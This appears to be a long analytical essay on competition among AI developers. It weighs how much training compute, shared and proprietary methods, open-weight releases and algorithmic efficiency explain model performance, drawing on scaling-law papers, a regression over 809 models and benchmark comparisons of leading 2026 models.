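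Economists would call models a complement to Meta's main business, because cheaper models make its apps and advertising more valuable. Christensen and colleagues argue that whether an innovation disrupts a company depends on how that company earns its money. Internet shopping hurt stores but helped mail-order retailers make more money in the way they already did. Similarly, a free model threatens developers that rely on fees, but it helps Nvidia sell chips and cloud companies rent them out.

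In July 2026 Meta charged for an AI model for the first time, through a paid service for developers, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Its First Pay-to-Use AI Model Outperforms Google* (2026). In August it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. But on October 12 it released a better model, Muse Wonder, as part of a push for subscription income (Faridi, 2026, *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Three days after releasing it, Meta published Muse Spark Open under a licence that lets "many developers" use it for free but limits commercial use.

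So Meta now sells its best model and gives away a weaker one, and Zuckerberg can no longer say that it has no model income to lose. His recent reasons for publishing weights are more political. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues against concentrating control of superintelligence in a few institutions, and he also wants American open models to beat Chinese ones. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in that position gives up little by publishing weights, because few customers would pay top prices for its models. Meta would probably publish less if it caught up.

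This makes sponsors unreliable, although the leaders can't count on them all stopping at once. Published weights stay published, and one willing sponsor at a time is enough to keep a recent model free. A free model can still be expensive to train, so this isn't really a case of cheap training beating expensive training. In an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models. A rich company can use a free model to hurt rivals whose only product is the model, but a poor company needs somebody else to pay for it.

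### Shrinking returns to compute

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use scaling laws to compare a leader whose budget grows every year with a "meek" developer on a fixed budget. They conclude that the meek developer's model ends up almost as good as the leader's.

They start from a version of Hoffmann's law in which a model trained with compute C has the loss

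L = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

with L₀ = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and the second term is the reducible loss. If the follower has compute F and the leader has more, M, then the gap between them is

gap = A·F^(−α) − A·M^(−α)

L₀ cancels out of the gap. The leader's term, A·M^(−α), shrinks as M grows but never reaches zero, so the gap is always smaller than A·F^(−α), the follower's reducible loss. Even a leader with unlimited compute could not get further ahead than that, so a leader can keep a large lead in loss only while the follower's reducible loss stays large.

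In the model the follower doesn't stay bad, because progress elsewhere helps it for free. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and that better algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as effective. The same budget therefore goes 3.9 times as far every year, which cuts the follower's reducible loss by 19%. The leader gets these gains too and also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its reducible loss falls by 34%. If both start with $1,000, or about 10^20 FLOP, the formula gives:

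| Years | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap between the leader and the follower peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks. By year ten, the leader has more than 300,000 times the follower's effective compute but leads by only 0.088.

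Diminishing returns limit the gap, but that limit falls only because the follower keeps getting better chips and better algorithms. If it got the cheaper chips but none of the new algorithms, its reducible loss would fall by only 5% a year. The gap would peak at about 0.55 after nearly six years and would still be about 0.49 after ten. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the growth rate of the leader's spending made little difference, but how quickly methods spread matters a great deal. The argument therefore depends on the claim that followers can copy methods cheaply.

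The gap also closes slowly. In the table, it does not fall below half its peak until year ten. A lab that could charge for its lead throughout that decade might not mind much if the lead had shrunk by the end.

A small gap in loss may also lead to a large gap in useful work. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. They are hard to tell apart on a single step, but if any mistake ruins a 100-step task, the first succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the second about 90%.

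The leader's advantage on long tasks depends on the ratio of the error rates rather than the difference. If a model's error rate per step were proportional to its reducible loss, which is only a guess, the follower in year ten would make about seven times as many mistakes per step as the leader. The leader could then do tasks about seven times as long with the same chance of success. That ratio would keep growing by 22% a year, even as the gap in loss narrowed.

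The follower still catches up on any task of a fixed length. Once its own error rate falls to 0.1% per step, it too completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues model tasks of several steps by raising a benchmark score to a power, and find that with more steps the leader's advantage lasts longer but still ends. Their method probably understates the size of that advantage, because they fitted it to models that never scored above 80%. Even the best of those models would finish a ten-step task only 11% of the time, so it could lead another by at most 11 percentage points. On the other hand, real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so they fail long tasks less often than this calculation implies. Whether cheaper rivals can overturn the leaders then depends on whether buyers have a fixed list of tasks or will keep finding longer ones, which is much the same question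 as whether they can have more quality than they need.

In late 2026, the weakest assumption seems to be that all models are learning the same thing. Models trained to predict human text all approach the same limit, which is perfect prediction. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for solving tasks, and there is no obvious reason its skill should stop at what the text contains. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they are uncertain whether their model applies when AIs train on their own synthetic data or on data chosen to suit their progress. They also concede that a rival with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away in competitive settings, where a small edge can decide who wins, although returns may diminish again near perfect play. Cyber attack and defence would be one such setting. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but differ greatly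 in capability, which shows that capability can change a lot with little change in the quantity they model.

Their own data give only limited support. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models by 2025. But scores on any test bunch together as they approach the maximum, and a cheap model may be a small model from the leading developer, so this is weak evidence about competition between developers. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even seemed to grow, and they called the evidence inconclusive.

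### A new method could reset the race

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start a small lab called Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do, and thought the field had returned to research, "just with big computers".

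Sutskever's main evidence is how badly models generalise. They need vastly more examples than people do and still make strange mistakes on tasks close to those they have mastered, whereas a teenager learns to drive with fairly little practice. So a much better way of learning must exist, and Sutskever thinks that finding it won't take the largest computers. The history of the transformer supports him, since Barnett traced its experiments to a single machine with eight chips. Sutskever also said that his lab's compute disadvantage was smaller than it looked, because it had raised $3 billion and the big companies had to use much of their compute to serve customers. He has an obvious interest in all of this being true, but the point about machine and human learning doesn't depend on his lab.

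Other researchers have made similar bets. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found a company that works on models of the physical world, because he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Magic, a small American start-up, is also betting on its own methods. Unlike the cheap followers, these labs aren't trying to copy the leading models. If one of them succeeded, it could take the outright lead.

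A small rival that took the lead with a new method would find it harder to keep that lead, because the larger developers could copy the method and run it on far more chips. *Foundations for Growth* draws a similar conclusion from business history. When an innovation gives the best customers a better product, established companies aren't always first to sell it, but they almost always win because they have more resources and more at stake. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, though OpenAI had not published its method. A leading lab could probably copy a small rival at least as quickly.

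The newcomer could keep its lead if others could not work out the method, or if extra chips did little to improve it. A small lab that sells nothing might keep the secret longer, because outsiders would have no outputs to study, but it would have no revenue and would have to persuade investors to wait. A method that gained little from more compute would be an exception to Sutton's bitter lesson. If the new method instead followed that lesson, its discovery would make the leaders' chips more valuable.

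The leading labs are also looking for new methods. In the year after Sutskever's interview, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again, and much of the gain seems to have come from efficiency rather than size. That supports his view that research ideas matter, but these ideas came from a company that already had the chips.

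## How much of a model's performance training compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested the scale view in the most direct way, by measuring how closely performance follows training compute across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, uses "secret sauce" to mean methods that let one developer get more out of the same compute than others can. They concluded that compute explains most of the rise in the best scores but much less of the difference between ordinary models. This is probably right for those years, although some of their compute figures look too high. Since then, the best models have improved a great deal without equally large increases in the compute used for a single training run.

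### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, which is a multiple-choice test, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

In this equation, y is the corrected score, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which can keep rising as the score nears 100%. The period term captures methods that the whole field adopted, and the developer term captures methods specific to one developer, its "secret sauce". The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model, such as its fine-tuning. The coefficient 0.789 means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 (e^0.789). A model that scored 50% would then score 69%, and one that scored 80% would score 90%.

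The other terms can also be expressed as compute multipliers, by working out how much extra compute would have raised the score as much:

M = 10^(effect / 0.789)

Models from late 2024 and early 2025 outperformed models with the same compute from the year to September 2023 by 0.692. Dividing this by 0.789, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. Over roughly a year and a half, shared methods therefore improved performance by the same amount as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

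The same formula gives each developer's multiplier relative to small developers. The ranges below come from the published standard errors and assume 0.789 is exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Developer | Effect | Compute multiplier | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60.5 | 37–99 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2–380 |
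| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to be of much use, since the data are compatible with either company being anywhere from several times less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient. The multipliers for Nvidia and Microsoft are high and precise, but they don't show that these companies had found a way to reach the frontier with less compute, because both made small models with the help of larger ones. Microsoft, for instance, trained its Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Mertens and colleagues count such "teacher models" as "secret sauce" rather than as part of the small model's training compute, which makes the small model look more efficient.

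Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Among the ten main developers, after adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times the compute to match one at the 90th. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do badly on an academic test. But the variation also suggests that training a good model depends partly on luck and trial and error, even for a skilled company.

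Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, developers explain 14%, and 47% remains unexplained. The unexplained share is large partly because many of the models are fine-tuned from the same few base models. Mertens and colleagues found training-data figures for 211 base models, which were used to make 770 entries on their leaderboard, and each entry is assigned the compute of its base model. Differences in score between models with the same base therefore add to the variation that compute cannot explain. Among the main developers' own models, compute explains 45% of the variation.

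### Why compute matters more at the frontier

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. In the last period it was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues put the increase in compute between them at about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. The log-odds rose by 2.5, and the regression divides that rise as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
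| --- | --- |
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |

Compute thus accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. The remainder is negative because GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for an OpenAI model trained with that much compute, while Llama 2 70B performed better than expected for a Meta model trained with its amount.

Mertens and colleagues also estimate that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure is harder to interpret because it divides up a score rather than a change in score, and it depends on where one starts counting compute. Counting from about 10^18 FLOP gives their shares of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Counting from 10^21 FLOP would lower these to about 62% and 84%.

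The results are very different below the frontier. The main developers needed 10^23.1 FLOP to reach a score of 15% in January 2023. By the end of the data, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached it with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. The regression attributes the main developers' saving about equally to shared methods and proprietary ones.

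Even this saving may partly reflect which compute was counted. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure seems to leave out the compute used to train the original. A developer without a larger model to start from would have needed more compute.

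The contrast between the frontier and the rest follows largely from how developers use better methods. As Amodei argued, a developer aiming for the top score adopts a better method without cutting its spending, and in these years compute grew far more than methods improved. A developer aiming for a fixed score spends less with each improvement. The choice of models also exaggerates the contrast, because the smallest model to pass a threshold is bound to be efficient, while the top scorer is usually very large.

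The frontier result compares a model from 2023 with one from 2025, so it reflects growth over time. Rivals at any one date differ much less in compute. According to the regression, OpenAI's 1.5-fold advantage in chips over Anthropic would raise a score of 80% to only about 82%, while a tenfold advantage would raise it to 90%. A rival with a compute multiplier of ten would cancel even that substantial lead, and the estimated differences between developers are about that large.

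### Problems with the compute figures

Closed developers rarely disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledged were very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 looks too high. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he calls "pretty irresponsible". He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027. If GPT-4.5 took 10^26.5 FLOP, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the improvement.

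Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute again seemed to account for most of the rise in log-odds, 1.5 out of about 1.8. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, is almost certainly a mistake. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. According to DeepSeek's technical report, it has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six FLOP by all 671 billion parameters and by the number of tokens gives 10^25.8. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24, an eighteenth as much.

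With the corrected figure and the same coefficient, compute contributes only about 0.5 of the 1.8, or roughly a quarter, so the check supports the main result less well than it appears to. The mistake also helps explain why DeepSeek, a company known for efficiency, has the lowest multiplier of any main developer. The error probably affects few of the 809 models, but some of the best are among them.

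The coefficient itself is uncertain. It is 0.467 among the main developers' 61 larger models and 1.096 among their 61 smaller ones. With a coefficient of 0.467, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain only about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and the multiplier for shared methods would rise from 7.5 to about 51. The estimates of shared progress in the full sample are also doubtful. The period effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, which would mean that shared methods stopped improving for most of a year.

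Other checks are more reassuring. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with finer time periods and with MATH Level 5, a test of difficult maths problems, where compute's share at the frontier went from 75% to 73%. Taken together, the checks still support the broad conclusion that the frontier could not have moved as far as it did between 2022 and early 2025 without vastly more compute, but the figure of 80–90% is too precise.

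The larger limitation is that the data end in March 2025, just before reasoning models took over the frontier completely. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, compute was still the largest contributor to progress at the frontier, but its share was smaller.

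### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was the better model, but it very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI started from a smaller pretrained model and used more compute in the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning.

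Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let them cut pretraining spending to about a tenth without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and no change in later spending. The factor of ten is rough and varies with the benchmark.

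Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5, though doing so might have produced a still better model. Reinforcement learning on a larger model requires slower and more expensive experiments, as well as tasks and graders that take months to build, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster.

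GPT-5, whose final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, is a clear counterexample to the idea that the larger run wins. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the richer developer wins, because final runs use only a small part of a developer's research compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, so it probably used more compute overall to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

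Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Compute for reinforcement learning was growing rapidly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. Epoch AI expected it to rival pretraining compute soon, after which further gains would again need larger budgets. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not give the amount of compute they took.

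Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that people overestimate the compute used to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. That is less than a fortieth of the figure that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5. Even if GPT-4.5 took only 10^26.5 FLOP, Anthropic was training better models with less than a third of that compute more than a year later.

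Thirty thousand H100 chips, less than 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. So many more developers than the few leaders could do the final training run for a frontier model, provided they knew exactly what to run. The leaders' extra chips must matter mainly for research and serving customers. The regression cannot measure the effect of either, because it includes only the compute used to train the finished model.

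Like GPT-4o and o3, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss as one another and differed in capability because of later training. According to oaoage, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

### How alike the leading models are

If the leading labs use similar methods and amounts of compute, their models should be about equally good, and on the whole they are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A score means nothing alone, but equal differences in score are meant to represent equal progress. Epoch AI notes that when the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

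In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. Release dates alone account for about half of the gap, because Fable 5.2 came out two months after GPT-6 Astra.

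Small gaps on the index can reflect real differences in capability. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which was three points behind. But the ranking depends on which tests the index includes. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, puts Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on the company's own general index. The ranking also varies by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee finds Astra ahead in mathematics, with a record 170 points, and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

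A model's test score can depend more on how the test is run than on which company developed the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments and makes them work out the rules. On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to reviews that Mowshowitz published in November. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. That 37-point difference is about four times the gap between the two companies' models on the standard setup. Published loss curves can't be used to rank the models either, because each company measures loss on its own code.

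Leading models differ more in cost than in capability. On the Artificial Analysis index for coding agents, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 all scored about 67, but Astra used a fifth as many tokens as Opus 5 and cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5. Developers whose models are similarly capable can therefore still compete on efficiency, as one would expect if shared knowledge and similar budgets determine how capable the best models are but individual models vary.

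The lead also changes often. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 as the record holder from December 2024, then Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 31, 2025, and then OpenAI's o3 16 days later. Google had more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in October 2026 it was only just getting as close to the frontier as it had been in February. Compute did not determine the order of the three companies, at least over a span of months.

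The timing of each lab's progress may explain this. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) split the ECI trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which put it in front. Anthropic's rate did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart.

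If so, the leading labs do share a recipe, but a new part of it can take a rich and capable competitor a year to use fully. DeepSeek needed only four months to follow o1 with R1, so producing a first reasoning model may be much easier than getting all the benefit from the method. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing AI research. The ECI data are too sparse to decide between the two explanations, since both predict a faster rise after late 2025.

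### Meta and xAI

Two companies with huge numbers of chips have failed to join the leaders for long. Meta was about five months behind the frontier on the ECI in July 2024. In 2025 it trained Llama 4 Behemoth with more than three times the compute of GPT-4, but Epoch AI says the model did not clearly beat competing labs' best models. By February 2026 Meta was more than 19 months behind. After setting up a new lab and hiring new people to run it, Meta matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the coding index in September 2026 with Muse Spark 1.3.

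Meta's decline is good evidence that compute is not enough. It had nearly as many chips as Anthropic, although it also needs them to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, so its language models had fewer than the comparison suggests. Its recovery suggests that compute still matters. Meta could replace its researchers and catch up within months because it still had the chips and the money, whereas a small company that fell 19 months behind probably could not have tried again. The evidence for the recovery is limited to one coding index, and Muse Spark 1.3 may be weaker at other tasks.

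xAI is closer to a pure test of scale, since Elon Musk founded it only in 2023 and its main advantage was the speed at which it built data centres. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, used more data in pretraining than any other model at the time but was not markedly better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said there that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy".

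xAI's Grok 4 was only about a month behind the frontier when it came out, though the company was just two years old. This suggests that enough chips and published methods can bring a newcomer almost level, but they did not keep xAI there. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, xAI in 2026 was losing key staff and had become so unimportant that it could not use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. Its parent company still owns Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names as the largest AI data centre in the world.

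Neither company is much evidence on whether a cheaper rival could lead, because neither was short of compute. They do show that researchers and methods matter a good deal among developers with plenty of it. The fate of Colossus 1 also makes the match between chips and rank at the end of 2025 harder to interpret. Developers with good models attract customers and investors, and can then buy more chips or take over those that a weaker company cannot use. So the leaders have the most compute partly because they were already ahead.

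## Whether better methods can stand in for compute

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given quality, because they keep finding better algorithms and training text. Most estimates put the saving between twofold and tenfold a year. At that pace, a rival with a tenth of a leader's compute could reach the leader's present level in about one to three years without spending more. But the leader can use better methods too, so a rival with less compute can catch up only if it has methods the leader lacks, or if the leader gains less from the same ones. Over the past decade, though, the biggest changes in method seem to have helped large developers most. The strongest evidence for an exception comes from the start-up Magic, which reported in September 2026 that it had matched a leading open-weight model's pretraining with about a fiftieth of the compute.

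### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then took Hoffmann's scaling law and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years went by:

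L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^a + B/(D·e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase the effective parameters and the effective text. Training compute is about 6ND, so "effective compute" grows at the rate g + h. If the effective parameters and the effective text each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

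The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, by an estimate with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Over the whole period, growth in compute still contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Ho himself called this clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his February 2026 review of such estimates for Epoch AI. If the labs with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit can attribute the effect of better methods to scale, or the reverse. Ho cites the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one, and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

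### Why the estimates disagree

Two other well-known figures are similar to this one but do not confirm it, because the three measure different things, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, points out. Amodei guessed that methods improve about fourfold a year, and a 2025 study of AI prices led by Hans Gundlach of MIT estimated about threefold. Gundlach's figure is for inference, and measures how fast the cost of running a model of a given quality falls, excluding the effect of cheaper chips. The post attributes most of that fall to companies distilling their large models into small ones.

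Amodei's fourfold figure is about training, but his wording suggests that it includes better hardware. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year, and dividing his figure by 1.4 gives about 2.9-fold, close to Ho's estimate.

The blog post's writer doubts that even this much comes from better algorithms. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would multiply to about 16,000, but the writer could account for perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the transformer and the correction that Hoffmann's group made to the balance of parameters and text. Some of Amodei's multipliers may count the same progress twice. If a company buys more chips and has trouble connecting them, the share of their peak speed that it can use might fall from 60% to 40%. When its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, although an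 outsider would see only that it has more chips. The writer has never trained a language model and concedes that Amodei knows far more about it. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, cites a gain of more than tenfold on one common-sense test among publicly documented model families, without any distillation or synthetic text.

The post also gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a small public project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The writer guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to that 600-fold saving, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. The last three, all software improvements, together cut the cost about 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year.

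A much higher figure comes from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of loss and covers later training as well as pretraining. It tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of a series of scores, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

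One critic objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than necessary, the next competently trained model will look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 set the starting point at one score, for instance, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, which was too soon for algorithms to have improved tenfold. But when the author removed both models, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.

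The results have other problems. The rates at different scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so choosing other scores or weights could easily change the answer. Newer developers have also had more opportunity to train for the tests, and the estimate leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering. Still, the author and the critic made similar forecasts for the following year, with reductions of 20-fold and about 13-fold.

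| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Reduction per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Amodei | Training to a given capability, probably including better chips | 4-fold |
| Gundlach's price study | Running a model of a given quality, excluding cheaper chips | 3-fold |
| MIRI | Training to a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
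| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training to a given capability | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures how fast followers catch up, and followers have help that the first developer lacked. They know that the result is possible, and they can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In an early example that Ho describes, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the stronger model's capability for 3% of the compute. The leader can distill its own models into cheaper ones, but it has no stronger model to learn from when advancing the frontier. So a 20-fold rate of catching up does not imply that the frontier would advance as if compute had grown 20-fold.

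### Who gains when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of who benefits when chips or algorithms improve. The price of chips determines how much compute a developer gets for its money, and its algorithms determine how much performance it gets from that compute. An improvement in chips or algorithms has two effects: more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

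The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on each model, and a new capability would initially cost $1 billion. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the largest developer gets the capability after one year, the middle one after two and the smallest after three. By the third year, the largest can train a model that would originally have cost $100 billion. At Ho's rate of 2.7-fold a year, each smaller developer would trail the next larger one by about 28 months instead of 12, and at MIRI's 60-fold a year by about seven. Faster progress in methods shortens the lag, but the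 largest developer always has ten times the effective compute of the next.

So in this model, better methods let cheap rivals match old language models sooner, but don't let them take the lead. The model depends on three simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later relax: spending stays constant, everyone gets the same methods, and nobody can use a language model that somebody else trained.

The leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They also keep more of their methods to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers now get the leading labs' methods mainly through leaks, from staff who change employers, or by having the same ideas themselves. Many Chinese developers still publish their methods, so the leaders can learn from them without disclosing their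 own. Some of the leaders also design their own chips, which they probably get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do. The release of model weights narrows the gap, because a small company can then use a model it could never have afforded to train.

Small developers gain most on tasks where performance can improve only so far. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement was worth little. The leading developer keeps more of its advantage in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, where a small edge decides who wins. It may also be the only developer with a new capability for a while. Chatbots became useful once models could write coherent text, and at first only the largest investors could train such models.

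### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Pilz and colleagues' argument does not depend on whether a new method helps all developers equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this and found that the most important changes of the past decade helped large training runs far more than small ones.

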